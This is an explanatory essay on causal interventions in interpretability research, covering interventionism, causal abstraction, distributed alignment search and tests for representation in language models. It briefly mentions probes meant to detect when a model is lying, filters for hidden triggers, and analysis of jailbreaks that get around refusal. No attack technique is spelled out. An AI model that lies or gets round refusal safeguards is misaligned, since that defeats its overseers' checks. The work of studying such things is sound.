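The preference for intervention also has a basis in the philosophy of science. Millière and Buckner rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables stay fixed. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down will not bring rain. Similarly, a probe can detect information in a network's activations even if changing that information would not affect the network's output.

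The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a family of theories that treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects". Earlier versions tried to explain causation mainly in terms of human action. They face many difficulties, including the criticism that they are circular, because manipulating something already means causing a change in it. Later versions do not try to reduce causation to anything else. Woodward's *Methodology, ontology, and interventionism* (2015) defends the approach as a contribution to scientific method, not as a theory of what causation ultimately is. That is enough for interpretability researchers, who need a way to find which activations matter.

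Neural networks suit this method unusually well. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a small network by three equations,

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are activations, and Y is the output. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations, for example by setting a number in H₂ to zero. Nothing inside the network is random, so the same input and the same intervention always give the same result. A researcher can run a network twice with a single number changed and attribute any difference in Y to that change. Chance comes in only if the program then picks words at random according to Y. The researcher still has to find out whether the result holds for other inputs.

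Neuroscientists also intervene, for instance by switching off genes or using light to activate modified neurons. But nobody can put a brain back into exactly its earlier state and run it again with one value copied from another occasion. Millière and Buckner argue that interchange interventions give researchers more control over networks than neuroscientists can currently hope to have over brains. They add that these methods usually require full access to a network's internal numbers, which companies often keep private, and that some need a great deal of computing power.

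This control lets researchers test specific predictions. Millière and Buckner describe a 2021 study of how BERT makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, as in "the keys that the man holds are old". The researchers altered the activation at the position of the missing verb so that it wrongly encoded the verb as inside the clause, or changed it in the opposite direction. If BERT used clause boundaries as English grammar requires, the first change should produce more agreement errors and the second fewer. The study found that BERT did use the boundaries in this way. General damage to the network could explain a rise in errors after the first change, but not a fall after the second.

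### The sentiment neuron

An early and often-cited example of the method involves a neuron that tracked whether an Amazon review was favourable. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network with a state of 4,096 numbers on 82 million reviews. A simple classifier that used all 4,096 told positive film reviews from negative ones with 92.88% accuracy, and a threshold on just one of them reached 92.30%. Almost everything the network retained about sentiment therefore seemed to be in that one number, although nobody had trained the network to judge sentiment.

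This was still only a correlation. Radford and colleagues then fixed the number while the network wrote new reviews. At 1, the network wrote lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 (0 in Li and colleagues' account) it wrote complaints about broken products and wasted money. The negative reviews sometimes included positive sentences, possibly because the training data contained over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The paper illustrates the effect with a few random samples and does not measure how often it occurred.

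Li and colleagues consider the neuron a causal but incomplete world model. It represents the writer's attitude and affects the tone of the text, but it does not determine which character comes next. They mention a later study that cast doubt on the neuron's role in prediction, but they consider its results unclear.

### Planned rhymes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied the same standard to a much larger network, the commercial chatbot model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy that used 30 million "features", artificial neurons that often respond to one recognisable concept, in place of the model's own neurons. They then drew diagrams of how the features influenced one another on a particular prompt. Because these diagrams describe the copy, the researchers treat them as hypotheses about Claude and test them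 by intervening on Claude itself.

In a simple case, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The diagram suggested that Claude first identifies the state as Texas. If so, replacing Texas with another state inside the model should change the answer. The researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, and Claude then answered "Sacramento".

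In their best-known test, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. The researchers had expected Claude, which produces one word at a time, to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

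To test whether these features represented a plan, the researchers suppressed them and activated a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. They also activated the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. It also wrote the rest of the line to fit. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", with the "green" feature active, Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

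The 70% result is good evidence that a feature active at the line break can determine how the line ends, since few of these poems would otherwise have ended on "rabbit" or "green". It does not measure how often Claude plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude does not always plan or because their copy lacked the right features. They also say that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes.

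The researchers' method of intervention guarantees that some changes inside the network will agree with the diagram, so those changes are not evidence that the diagram is correct. The researchers therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output, which could have disagreed with the diagram.

Ma and Rui's later study of rhyme, *Where's the Plan?* (2026), shows how far probes and interventions can disagree. Ma and Rui used both on three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe at the next word. Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect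 at any layer. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line, and replacing the activation there did change the rhyme.

Unused information therefore seems to occur in practice. All three models have information about the rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma appears to use it there. Ma and Rui suggest that in the other two, the line break may simply pick up information from the rhyming word through attention, without any later computation using it. The main patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, and Gemma's rate varied between 40% and 90% across the pairs, so the exact figure is uncertain. The contrast between the models is much clearer, and Ma and Rui found it again with steering.

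They also traced how information about the rhyme reached the line break in Gemma. When they changed only what five attention heads carried there from the last word, the rhyme switched in 57% of samples. This was about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation.

*What's the plan?* (2026) extends the steering test to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering changed both the rhymes and the words leading up to them, which suggests that the basic effect is not unique to Claude, even if models differ in where they hold the relevant information.

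### Three meanings of "gold standard"

Researchers also use intervention to check the results of methods that only observe. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions along which activations vary most, and sparse autoencoders break activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers who use these methods often rely on intervention as the "final judge" of whether the features they find are meaningful.

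Researchers who call intervention the gold standard may mean that it is the best evidence available, that it is necessary, or that it is sufficient. A researcher can accept one of these claims and reject another.

The easiest claim to defend is that intervention is the best method available. Grant and colleagues call it "perhaps the most powerful approach" to finding out what a network's internal representations encode, even though their paper questions whether the states intervention creates are realistic. Millière and Buckner consider it more promising than behavioural tests or probes.

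Whether intervention is necessary depends on what a researcher wants to show. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many common claims in the field are causal, such as that an attention head mediates a behaviour or that a feature controls an ability. Correlation cannot establish them. Millière and Buckner make a similar point about representation. On mainstream philosophical theories, an activation represents something only if it carries information about that thing, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can misrepresent that thing. Standard probes test only the first condition, and showing that the network uses the information "requires suitable interventions".

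*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes how this requirement shaped research on whether language models have beliefs. Researchers first trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and the title of one early paper claimed that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that some of these probes did not generalise well, and that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. In response, other researchers used better data and intervened on the models. Changing activations along the direction their probes had found made the models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false.

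Intervention is unnecessary for other purposes. A safety filter that detects a hidden trigger, for example, needs only the information to be present. Woodward's definition does not require anyone to perform an experiment either, because it concerns what would happen if someone did. In the toy network, anyone who reads the output formula can see that changing the first number would have no effect. Large networks are rarely simple enough to analyse this way, so in practice researchers have to run the experiment.

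A much stronger claim is that intervention is sufficient: if a network responds to interventions as a world model or an algorithm predicts, nothing more is needed to show that the network has it. Li and colleagues do not claim this, since a causal effect is only one of their criteria for an interesting world model. Nor do Millière and Buckner, who also require that a representation can be wrong and call the Othello results "tentative evidence". The clearest supporters of the claim are among researchers who work on causal abstraction, who hold that a network implements an algorithm if and only if matching interventions on the two always have matching effects.

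## The claim that passing interventions is what running an algorithm means

One view is that running an algorithm just means responding to interventions as the algorithm does. On this view, if every intervention on a network has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, the network runs the algorithm, and no further evidence is needed.

Bubble sort shows why this claim is plausible. It sorts a list of numbers by going through the list repeatedly and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. If a device sorts lists perfectly, you can't tell from its output which method it uses, because many methods would give the same result. But if it uses bubble sort, it must hold a partly sorted list after the second pass, and an experimenter who replaces that list with another should get the other list back in order. If the device passed every such test, for every pass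 and every list, it would be hard to say what else it could need to count as a bubble sorter.

The view also answers an old problem in philosophy. Early accounts held that a physical system runs a program if someone can map the system's states onto the program's so that the two go through matching sequences. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this condition is too easy to meet, because anyone can label a sequence of states after the event. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also affect one another as the program's parts do. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use the mathematics of causal abstraction to make this reply precise. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) similarly distinguishes computations that an observer reads into a system from those that show in how it responds to interventions.

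### An algorithm as a causal model

Geiger, Harding and Icard's main example is a puzzle from psychology. A child or an animal sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs contain matching objects or both contain different ones. The answer is "yes" for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but "no" for A, B, C, C. An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second does, and compares the results. Some researchers have argued that neural networks could not learn to solve such puzzles in a general way.

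To compare the algorithm with a network, we write the algorithm as a causal model. A causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that computes its value from other variables. Here A₁ to A₄ are the four objects. B₁ is "same" or "different" depending on A₁ and A₂, B₂ likewise depends on A₃ and A₄, and C is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree. Running the model means setting the inputs and computing the other variables in order. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a fixed value, for example by holding B₂ at "same" whatever A₃ and A₄ are. A network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables.

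An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab uses addition to show how to test whether a network runs a given algorithm. The algorithm adds the first two of three numbers, then adds the third. On 1, 3, 5, its partial sum is 4 and its answer is 9. On 4, 5, 6, its partial sum is 9. Replacing the first run's partial sum with the second's changes the first run's answer to 9 + 5 = 14. If part of a network holds the partial sum, copying its activation from the second run into the first should also produce 14. A network that added the last two numbers first would give the same answers on ordinary inputs, but copying its partial sum would produce 1 + 11 = 12.

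Geiger, Harding and Icard state the general condition in one line:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network (the low-level model) and H is the algorithm (the high-level one). L_i is the network with an intervention i in place, and Run(L_i) is the full list of values that the network's variables take under that intervention. The function τ (tau) translates this list into values for the algorithm's variables, while ω (omega) translates the intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The right-hand side is the list of values the algorithm produces under the translated intervention.

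The equation requires two procedures to give the same result for every intervention in a chosen set. A researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. If the algorithm has nothing between input and output, the network only has to give the same answers. Each intermediate variable adds further tests, which a network can fail even if all its ordinary answers are right.

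### A network built to match

In the simplest case, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of the network's variables. The groups cannot overlap, and some of the network's variables may belong to no group. If the equation holds under such a scheme, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network, which means it leaves out detail but represents the causal relationships correctly.

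Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand to illustrate this. It takes four numbers, x₁ to x₄, in place of the four objects. Its first layer computes

x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄, x₄ − x₃

and replaces any negative result with zero. The first two values therefore add up to the gap between the first pair of numbers, and the last two to the gap between the second pair. Call these gaps p and q. The second layer computes p − q and q − p, again with zero for negatives, along with p and q themselves. The output step multiplies these four values by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 and adds them up, which gives

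output = |p − q| − 0.99(p + q), or zero if this is negative

An output of zero means "yes" and a positive output means "no". If exactly one gap is zero, |p − q| equals p + q, so 1% of the other gap is left over and the answer is "no". If both gaps are zero, the output is zero and the answer is "yes". If neither gap is zero, the subtraction normally takes the result below zero, and the answer is again "yes".

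B₁ corresponds to the first two values of the first layer, which are both zero when the first pair matches. B₂ corresponds to the last two values. In the base input 1, 1, 3, 5, the first pair matches but the second doesn't, so the right answer is "no".

| Change to the first layer | First-layer values | Output | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 0.02 | no | no |
| Copy the first two values from a source beginning 4, 6 | (0, 2, 0, 2) | 0 | yes | yes |
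| Copy the last two values from a source ending 7, 7 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | yes | yes |
| Copy only the second value from a source beginning 6, 4 | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 0.02 | no | yes |

In the second row, the source makes the network treat the first pair as different. Both pairs are now different, so the algorithm predicts "yes", and the network outputs "yes" too. The last row tests a wrong hypothesis, that the second value alone corresponds to B₁. A source beginning 6, 4 has a different first pair, but its first-layer values begin (2, 0), so copying only the second value changes nothing. This failure shows that B₁ corresponds to the two values together.

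Even this network doesn't match the algorithm on every input. It wrongly answers "no" if neither gap is zero but one is more than 199 times the other. With gaps of 1 and 200, for example, the output is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01. The match is exact if the inputs can only be 0 or 1, as in Geiger, Harding and Icard's version of the algorithm.

The match also depends on which internal states the experimenter creates. No input makes the first two values (3, 3), because every input leaves at least one of them at zero. If the experimenter sets them to (3, 3) when the second pair is the same, the rule "equal means same" predicts "yes", but the output is 6 − 5.94 = 0.06, which means "no". The definition avoids this conflict by giving the algorithm's variables a value only for states that inputs can produce. An interchange intervention puts each group it copies into such a state, although it may combine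 groups in ways that no single input would.

If a task is small enough, every such intervention can be checked. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) built a larger network for the same puzzle, with three shapes as its objects. With 81 possible inputs, there are 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each of B₁ and B₂. They provide code to check that the network and the algorithm agree under every intervention.

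### Translating the state

A trained network rarely keeps each variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network that decides whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its state consists of two numbers,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

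and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. It is right for all four possible inputs.

The algorithm being tested stores the first input in V₁ and the second in V₂, then combines them. With a base input of (0, 1) and a source input of (1, 1), copying V₁ from the source into the base gives the algorithm two 1s, so it answers "true". In the network, the base produces the state (−0.34, 0.94) and the source produces (0.60, 1.28). Copying h₁ in the same way gives (0.60, 0.94). These values add up to 1.54, and the network answers "false", so the hypothesis fails if V₁ has to be a single neuron.

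But the network's state is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating both states back gives (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Copying the first coordinate from the source to the base gives (1, 1), which becomes (0.60, 1.28) when rotated forward again. The sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The experimenter has changed the axes used to describe the network's state, but not the network itself.

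An alignment map is a function that matches parts of a network's state to variables of the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this mapping a translation. It must be reversible, so that it loses no information and the experimenter can convert the changed state back to the network's original coordinates. By their definition, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system, where the translation comes from a suitable class. That class might contain only rotations, all reversible linear functions, or non-linear functions as well.

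### Finding an alignment map by training

With two dimensions, one can see the right rotation. With hundreds, someone has to search for it, and distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by training. It works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many dimensions each of the algorithm's variables will take up there.
2. Draw a base input and a source input, and work out the answer the algorithm gives after an interchange intervention on one variable.
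3. Rotate the network's states for both inputs with the current alignment map, copy the dimensions for that variable from the source to the base, and rotate the result back.
4. Run the rest of the network and compare its output with the algorithm's answer.
5. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeat with new inputs.

The intervention in the third step replaces the base state h_b with

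R⁻¹(P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh_s)

where h_s is the source state, R is the rotation and R⁻¹ undoes it. P₁ picks out the dimensions to copy, and P₀ picks out the rest. Training changes only R and leaves the network's own weights as they were. Unlike a probe, DAS learns which part of the state to swap so that the output changes correctly.

Networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The example with two inputs has 16 combinations of base and source. Copying h₁ gives the predicted answer in 15 of them, an IIA of 94%, and copying the rotated coordinate gives it in all 16. But a network that always answered "false" would be right in 12, so a score means little unless we know how easy the test is. IIA also compares only final answers, although the full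 condition covers the algorithm's intermediate variables too.

### What the search found in trained networks

Geiger and colleagues trained small networks with three layers on the puzzle of the two pairs, using random vectors as the objects. The networks solved it perfectly, even with objects they had not seen in training. The researchers then tested three algorithms, all of which also solve it perfectly. One works out the relation in both pairs, as in the model above. Another works out only the first pair's relation before the final step, and the third only records which object came first. For comparison, they searched for matching groups of neurons without any rotation, and also tested the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the one DAS had learned. The results for the first layer were:

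| Algorithm's intermediate variables | IIA with DAS | Best group of neurons | Closest alignment to neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation in both pairs | 88–100% | 60% | 73% |
| Relation in the first pair | 85–99% | 64% | 60% |
| Identity of the first object | 49–52% | 50% | 46% |

The ranges cover different sizes of network and different numbers of dimensions per variable. The networks did not match the algorithm that checks both pairs when compared neuron by neuron, but one matched it perfectly after a rotation. The third algorithm stayed close to the 50% expected by chance, so the interventions could be used to distinguish algorithms that give identical answers. The second algorithm is the first with one variable left out, which explains why the same network could nearly match both.

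Geiger and colleagues also checked whether the part that seemed to represent "the first pair is the same" actually encoded the first object. They searched within that part using a second rotation and again scored about 50%. They conclude that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm", which is a stronger claim than that it behaves as if it did.

The scores in the table may overstate the match, because they are the best of three runs and come from the same data that trained the rotation. To test what the search could find without any learning, the researchers ran DAS on networks with random weights. IIA stayed at chance in small networks and rose only when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16 numbers of input. They take this as evidence that DAS cannot create a new behaviour from random structure. It also means that the search can find some match in a large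 enough network even if the network has learned nothing.

A second experiment shows that even a perfect score can mislead about what a part of the network holds. The researchers used a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", but adding "not" to both reverses the direction. The algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word implies the second, as "taxi" implies "car". At BERT's ninth layer, DAS found a match with an IIA of 100%. But when Geiger and colleagues searched inside the part that matched the second variable, they found separate records of the two words, with an IIA of 97–98%. They describe the part as a data structure that holds the two words, not a representation of the relation between them. The intervention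 worked because copying both words also copies any relation between them.

Later work made the search practical for larger networks. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to the language model Alpaca, using a version of DAS that learns how many dimensions each variable needs. Researchers previously had to find this number by trial and error. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) compared interpretability methods on a benchmark, *MIB*, and found that DAS was the best at locating an algorithm's variables in language models. The features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers find without a particular algorithm in mind, did no better than single neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which methods with non-linear components did substantially better still.

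That result gives some reason to question the usual restriction to linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case where a large pretrained language model stores one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly, though researchers have found small recurrent networks that do. The Othello research is a reason to be cautious about concluding that a network stores something non-linearly, because the board seemed to be stored that way until Nanda and colleagues described the discs as "mine" and "yours".

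### From causal role to meaning

Geiger, Harding and Icard's philosophical argument starts from the premise that explaining behaviour by a computation is one way of explaining it by its causes. They acknowledge that some philosophers deny this. They also adopt Woodward's view that a causal explanation tells us what would happen if things were different. An algorithm that matches a network under every intervention answers every such question that can be put in the algorithm's terms. It also shows which internal change will produce which answer, so one can use it to control the network. Someone who still denies that the network implements the algorithm has to appeal to something beyond this kind of causal explanation, such as a theory of which mappings are natural.

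The definition also ensures that the algorithm's variables behave as separate parts. Changing two variables has the same result in either order, and setting one variable twice leaves only the second setting in effect. In the puzzle, a researcher can therefore reverse the network's result for the first pair without changing its result for the second.

Geiger, Harding and Icard use the same causal structure to explain what a network's internal parts represent. Suppose the inputs stand for two shapes and two faces, and the output for "yes" or "no". B₂ then has one value if the faces' expressions match and another if they do not, and this value affects the answer. On their account, B₂ means "these faces have the same expression" because it plays this role, and whatever plays the same role in a network inherits that meaning. In the hand-built network, the third and fourth values of the first layer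 play it. In a trained network, a region in a rotated space may do so, so the meaning need not belong to any particular neuron or group of neurons.

This account assumes the meaning of the inputs and outputs and explains only what lies between them. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* more cautiously accepts that observers may attach different meanings to the same activation, even though the activation's causal role is a fact about the system.

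Mistakes are harder to account for, and philosophers, including Harding in earlier work, commonly require that a representation can be wrong. Imagine a network that matches the algorithm except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. Strictly, it implements another algorithm with this exception built in, and it follows that algorithm without error. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, one has to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits slightly less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest possible reasons for this preference, such as that the simpler algorithm predicts more, or that the larger system tends to correct the error. Neither reason follows from the fact that the network and the algorithm respond to interventions in the same way, so that fact alone does not determine the content of a representation.

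### Implementation without much explanation

The definition does not specify which class of translations is suitable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if translations are unrestricted. Geiger, Harding and Icard still lean towards allowing every translation. They keep the concept of implementation broad and concede that even when a network does implement an algorithm, saying so may explain very little.

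They illustrate this with an odd circuit for the puzzle of the two pairs. One part, D₁, checks whether the two objects in the first pair are the same, but nothing uses the result. Another part, D₂, works out the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. Changing D₁ alone never affects the answer, so D₁ resembles the unused first number in the toy network that reported whether a door was open.

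Even so, a reversible translation turns this circuit into the algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results. D₁ becomes B₁, and B₂ is "same" whenever D₁ and D₂ agree. But interventions become much more elaborate. Copying an activation from another run would not be enough to set B₁ to "same", because an experimenter has to fix D₁ and also rewrite D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair.

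The circuit implements the algorithm under the broad definition. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that many people will feel it does not, but they think this feeling is really about what makes a good explanation. For a single, precisely described behaviour of one system, they find it hard to see what more a causal explanation could provide. Researchers usually want more, such as predictions about new inputs or the effects of further training, and for those purposes it matters whether the algorithm's variables correspond to something the system itself uses.

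Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, also define implementation by interventions, but they hold that matching effects are necessary but not sufficient for an account to be faithful to how a network works. In practice the two positions are closer than they sound. If a child solved the puzzle the way the odd circuit does, Geiger, Harding and Icard would be reluctant to explain the child's success by saying that the child represents whether two faces match, even though by their definition the child would be running an algorithm with a variable for that.

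## Why others say a causal effect is necessary but not enough

Intervening on a number inside a network can change the output even if the number is only a copy of something in the input, or an early version of an answer the network would have to give anyway. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore count a causal effect as only one of several conditions for an interesting world model. Many philosophers of representation and some specialists in causal inference agree that an effect on the output is not enough, though they differ on what else to require.

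### A simple map from state to world

Li and colleagues illustrate their definition with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room. A camera turns the room into an image, the function f₁ turns the image into the network's internal state, and f₂ turns that state into commands for the motors. The state contains a world model if a simple function g can read something about the room from it, such as the robot's place on a floor plan. That place must also be a simple function of the room itself, which they call φ₁. If α stands for the camera, then for every state w of the room

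φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

In words, finding the robot by looking at the room must give the same answer as reading its place from the network.

If g could be any function, this requirement would rule nothing out, because a researcher could pick any g and define φ₁ as its output. A very complicated g might also perform the computation itself, in which case its success would show only that the image held enough information and that f₁ had not destroyed it.

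The restriction on φ₁ matters just as much. Suppose g leaves the network's state unchanged, which is as simple as a function can be. The "world model" is then the whole state. If φ₂ is the same function as f₂, the equation for causal completeness, f₂(z) = φ₂(g(z)), holds for every state, so every intervention has the predicted effect. The candidate fails only because φ₁ would have to consist of the camera and half the network, which is not a simple description of a room.

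Nobody can write φ₁ as a formula for a real living room, or for the mood of someone writing a review. Li and colleagues suggest allowing functions that people can understand, such as a human reader's judgement that a review is favourable. They admit that this class of functions is vague.

### Information that was already in the input

They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input. Without this condition, a researcher may credit the network with something that was already in its data.

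Suppose a network receives the last two positions of an object moving at constant speed and predicts the next one. From positions 3 and 5 it computes a speed of 2, stores it, and adds it to 5 to predict 7. If a researcher changes the stored speed to 4, the prediction becomes 9, as it should if the network represents speed. But the speed is only the second input minus the first, so a linear probe on the raw input would have found the speed too.

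Li and colleagues give a much more general example, based on a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. Suppose that n numbers describe the full state of a changing system, and an observer records only one number at each step. Under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings preserve the whole state, up to a smooth and reversible change of coordinates. For a system with three numbers, seven readings are enough. A network trained to predict the next reading might therefore contain a faithful image of the whole system, even though it received only one number at each step. Simply keeping the last few inputs would achieve the same, although the result would look like a great feat of learning.

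Their other example is word embeddings, which are vectors learned from large amounts of text. Some directions in these embeddings correspond to gender or to the relation between a country and its capital. Researchers have long known that a table of how often words occur near one another already contains rough versions of these relations, and that a simple linear compression brings them out. If a network's input consists of such counts, its internal map of countries and capitals may come from the input rather than from learning.

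Li and colleagues apply the same caution to a 2023 finding that language models represent places and dates linearly, and say that more work is needed to show that the models learned these representations. The comparison is less direct here because a language model receives a sequence of tokens and has to gather any statistics about them during training.

A network that fails this condition may still use the information, as the one that stores a speed does. The intervention correctly identifies what the network uses, but we learn more from the result about the data than about anything the network derived.

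### Information that the task requires

A similar problem arises at the other end of the network. Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent" if no simple function can recover it from the output. (Other researchers use the word for abilities that appear suddenly during training.)

A network trained to classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable fails this condition. It must hold a value for sentiment somewhere before the output, and changing that value will change the classification, so the intervention's success is unsurprising. The toy network that output whether a door was open fails for the same reason. Its score was four times its second internal number, so dividing the score by four recovers that number.

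The sentiment neuron is more interesting because its network only had to predict the next character of a review. Othello-GPT is also a better case than the classifier. It outputs probabilities for moves, and many different boards can have the same set of legal moves, so the output alone does not determine the colour of every disc.

### Partial and local effects

A causally complete world model would let researchers describe everything the network does in terms of that model. Li and colleagues think this may be possible for small networks with artificial tasks, such as addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2.

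Li and colleagues' weaker condition concerns only one aspect of the output, which the researcher chooses, and a poor choice makes the test worthless. For example, a researcher could choose whether a text generator's output is a character. It always is, so any intervention on any activation will confirm the prediction. Li and colleagues therefore require an aspect that varies between inputs.

A world model may also work only for some inputs, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call such a model "local". In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas studied a language model tuned on descriptions of actions in a restricted setting and found evidence that it represented the resulting state. They did not show that this representation explained the model's behaviour on any other kind of text, and interventions confined to the same setting could not have shown it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect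 that local world models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems.

### Information, use and error

Philosophers have arrived at a similar list by asking when an internal state represents something. Many of them accept three conditions, which are that the state carries information about the thing, that the system uses this information, and that the state can be wrong. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns these conditions into tests for language models.

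A probe can test for information. The information that an activation h carries about a property P, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, is the amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about P:

I(P; h) = H(P) − H(P | h)

Here H(P) is the uncertainty about P before seeing h, measured in bits, and H(P | h) is what remains afterwards. A probe's expected error, also in bits, can't be lower than H(P | h), so h carries at least H(P) minus that error in information about P. If singular and plural nouns are equally common, H(P) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected error of 0.2 bits shows that the activation carries at least 0.8 bits.

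Testing whether a model uses a property requires an intervention. Harding asks for an ablation that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain and leaves probes for other properties almost unchanged. The model's output must then get worse in the way the hypothesis predicts. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" by giving 99% of its probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If the ablation changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using the noun's number. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", it may be doing worse at its task, but it still gives the singular verb most of the probability, so the result isn't evidence that it was using number.

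Even when an edit changes the output as predicted, it may do so for a different reason than the one researchers are testing. In another of Harding's examples, BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and prefers "waves" to "wave". Researchers remove the information about number, and the two forms become about equally likely, as expected. But the edit may also have scrambled the model's record of which words depend on which. The preference might then have disappeared because BERT could no longer identify the subject, rather than because it lacked information about number.

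Testing an explanation of an error requires a different intervention. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone attributes the error to BERT treating "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would change the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, again without disturbing other properties. If the explanation is right, BERT should now rate the sentence as more likely to be grammatical. Ablation can't provide this evidence, because it shows only that the network relies on the information when it gets the answer right.

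Harding regards these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient. Philosophers also disagree about whether a test for representation must include the possibility of error. For Harding, representation helps to explain a system's successes, and misrepresentation helps to explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts similar conditions on information and use, but denies that representation or misrepresentation explains anything by itself, and so concludes that the test need not include the possibility of error.

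Williams and colleagues point out that other theories of representation rely on a match in structure between internal states and the world. These theories would suggest other tests. Calling a state a belief requires more. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann first insisted that a belief must affect behaviour, and later proposed four criteria for beliefs in language models. They think a state can meet such criteria to varying degrees, so it makes more sense to ask how belief-like it is than whether it is a belief.

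### Questions of association, intervention and counterfactuals

Specialists in causal inference complain instead that researchers often use an experiment that answers one question to support a claim about a harder one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts these questions using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causation, in which each rung needs stronger evidence than the one below it. The paper's main example is refusal, when a chatbot turns down a harmful request. Users sometimes get around refusal with specially written prompts called jailbreaks.

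| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
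| Counterfactual | For this successful jailbreak, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

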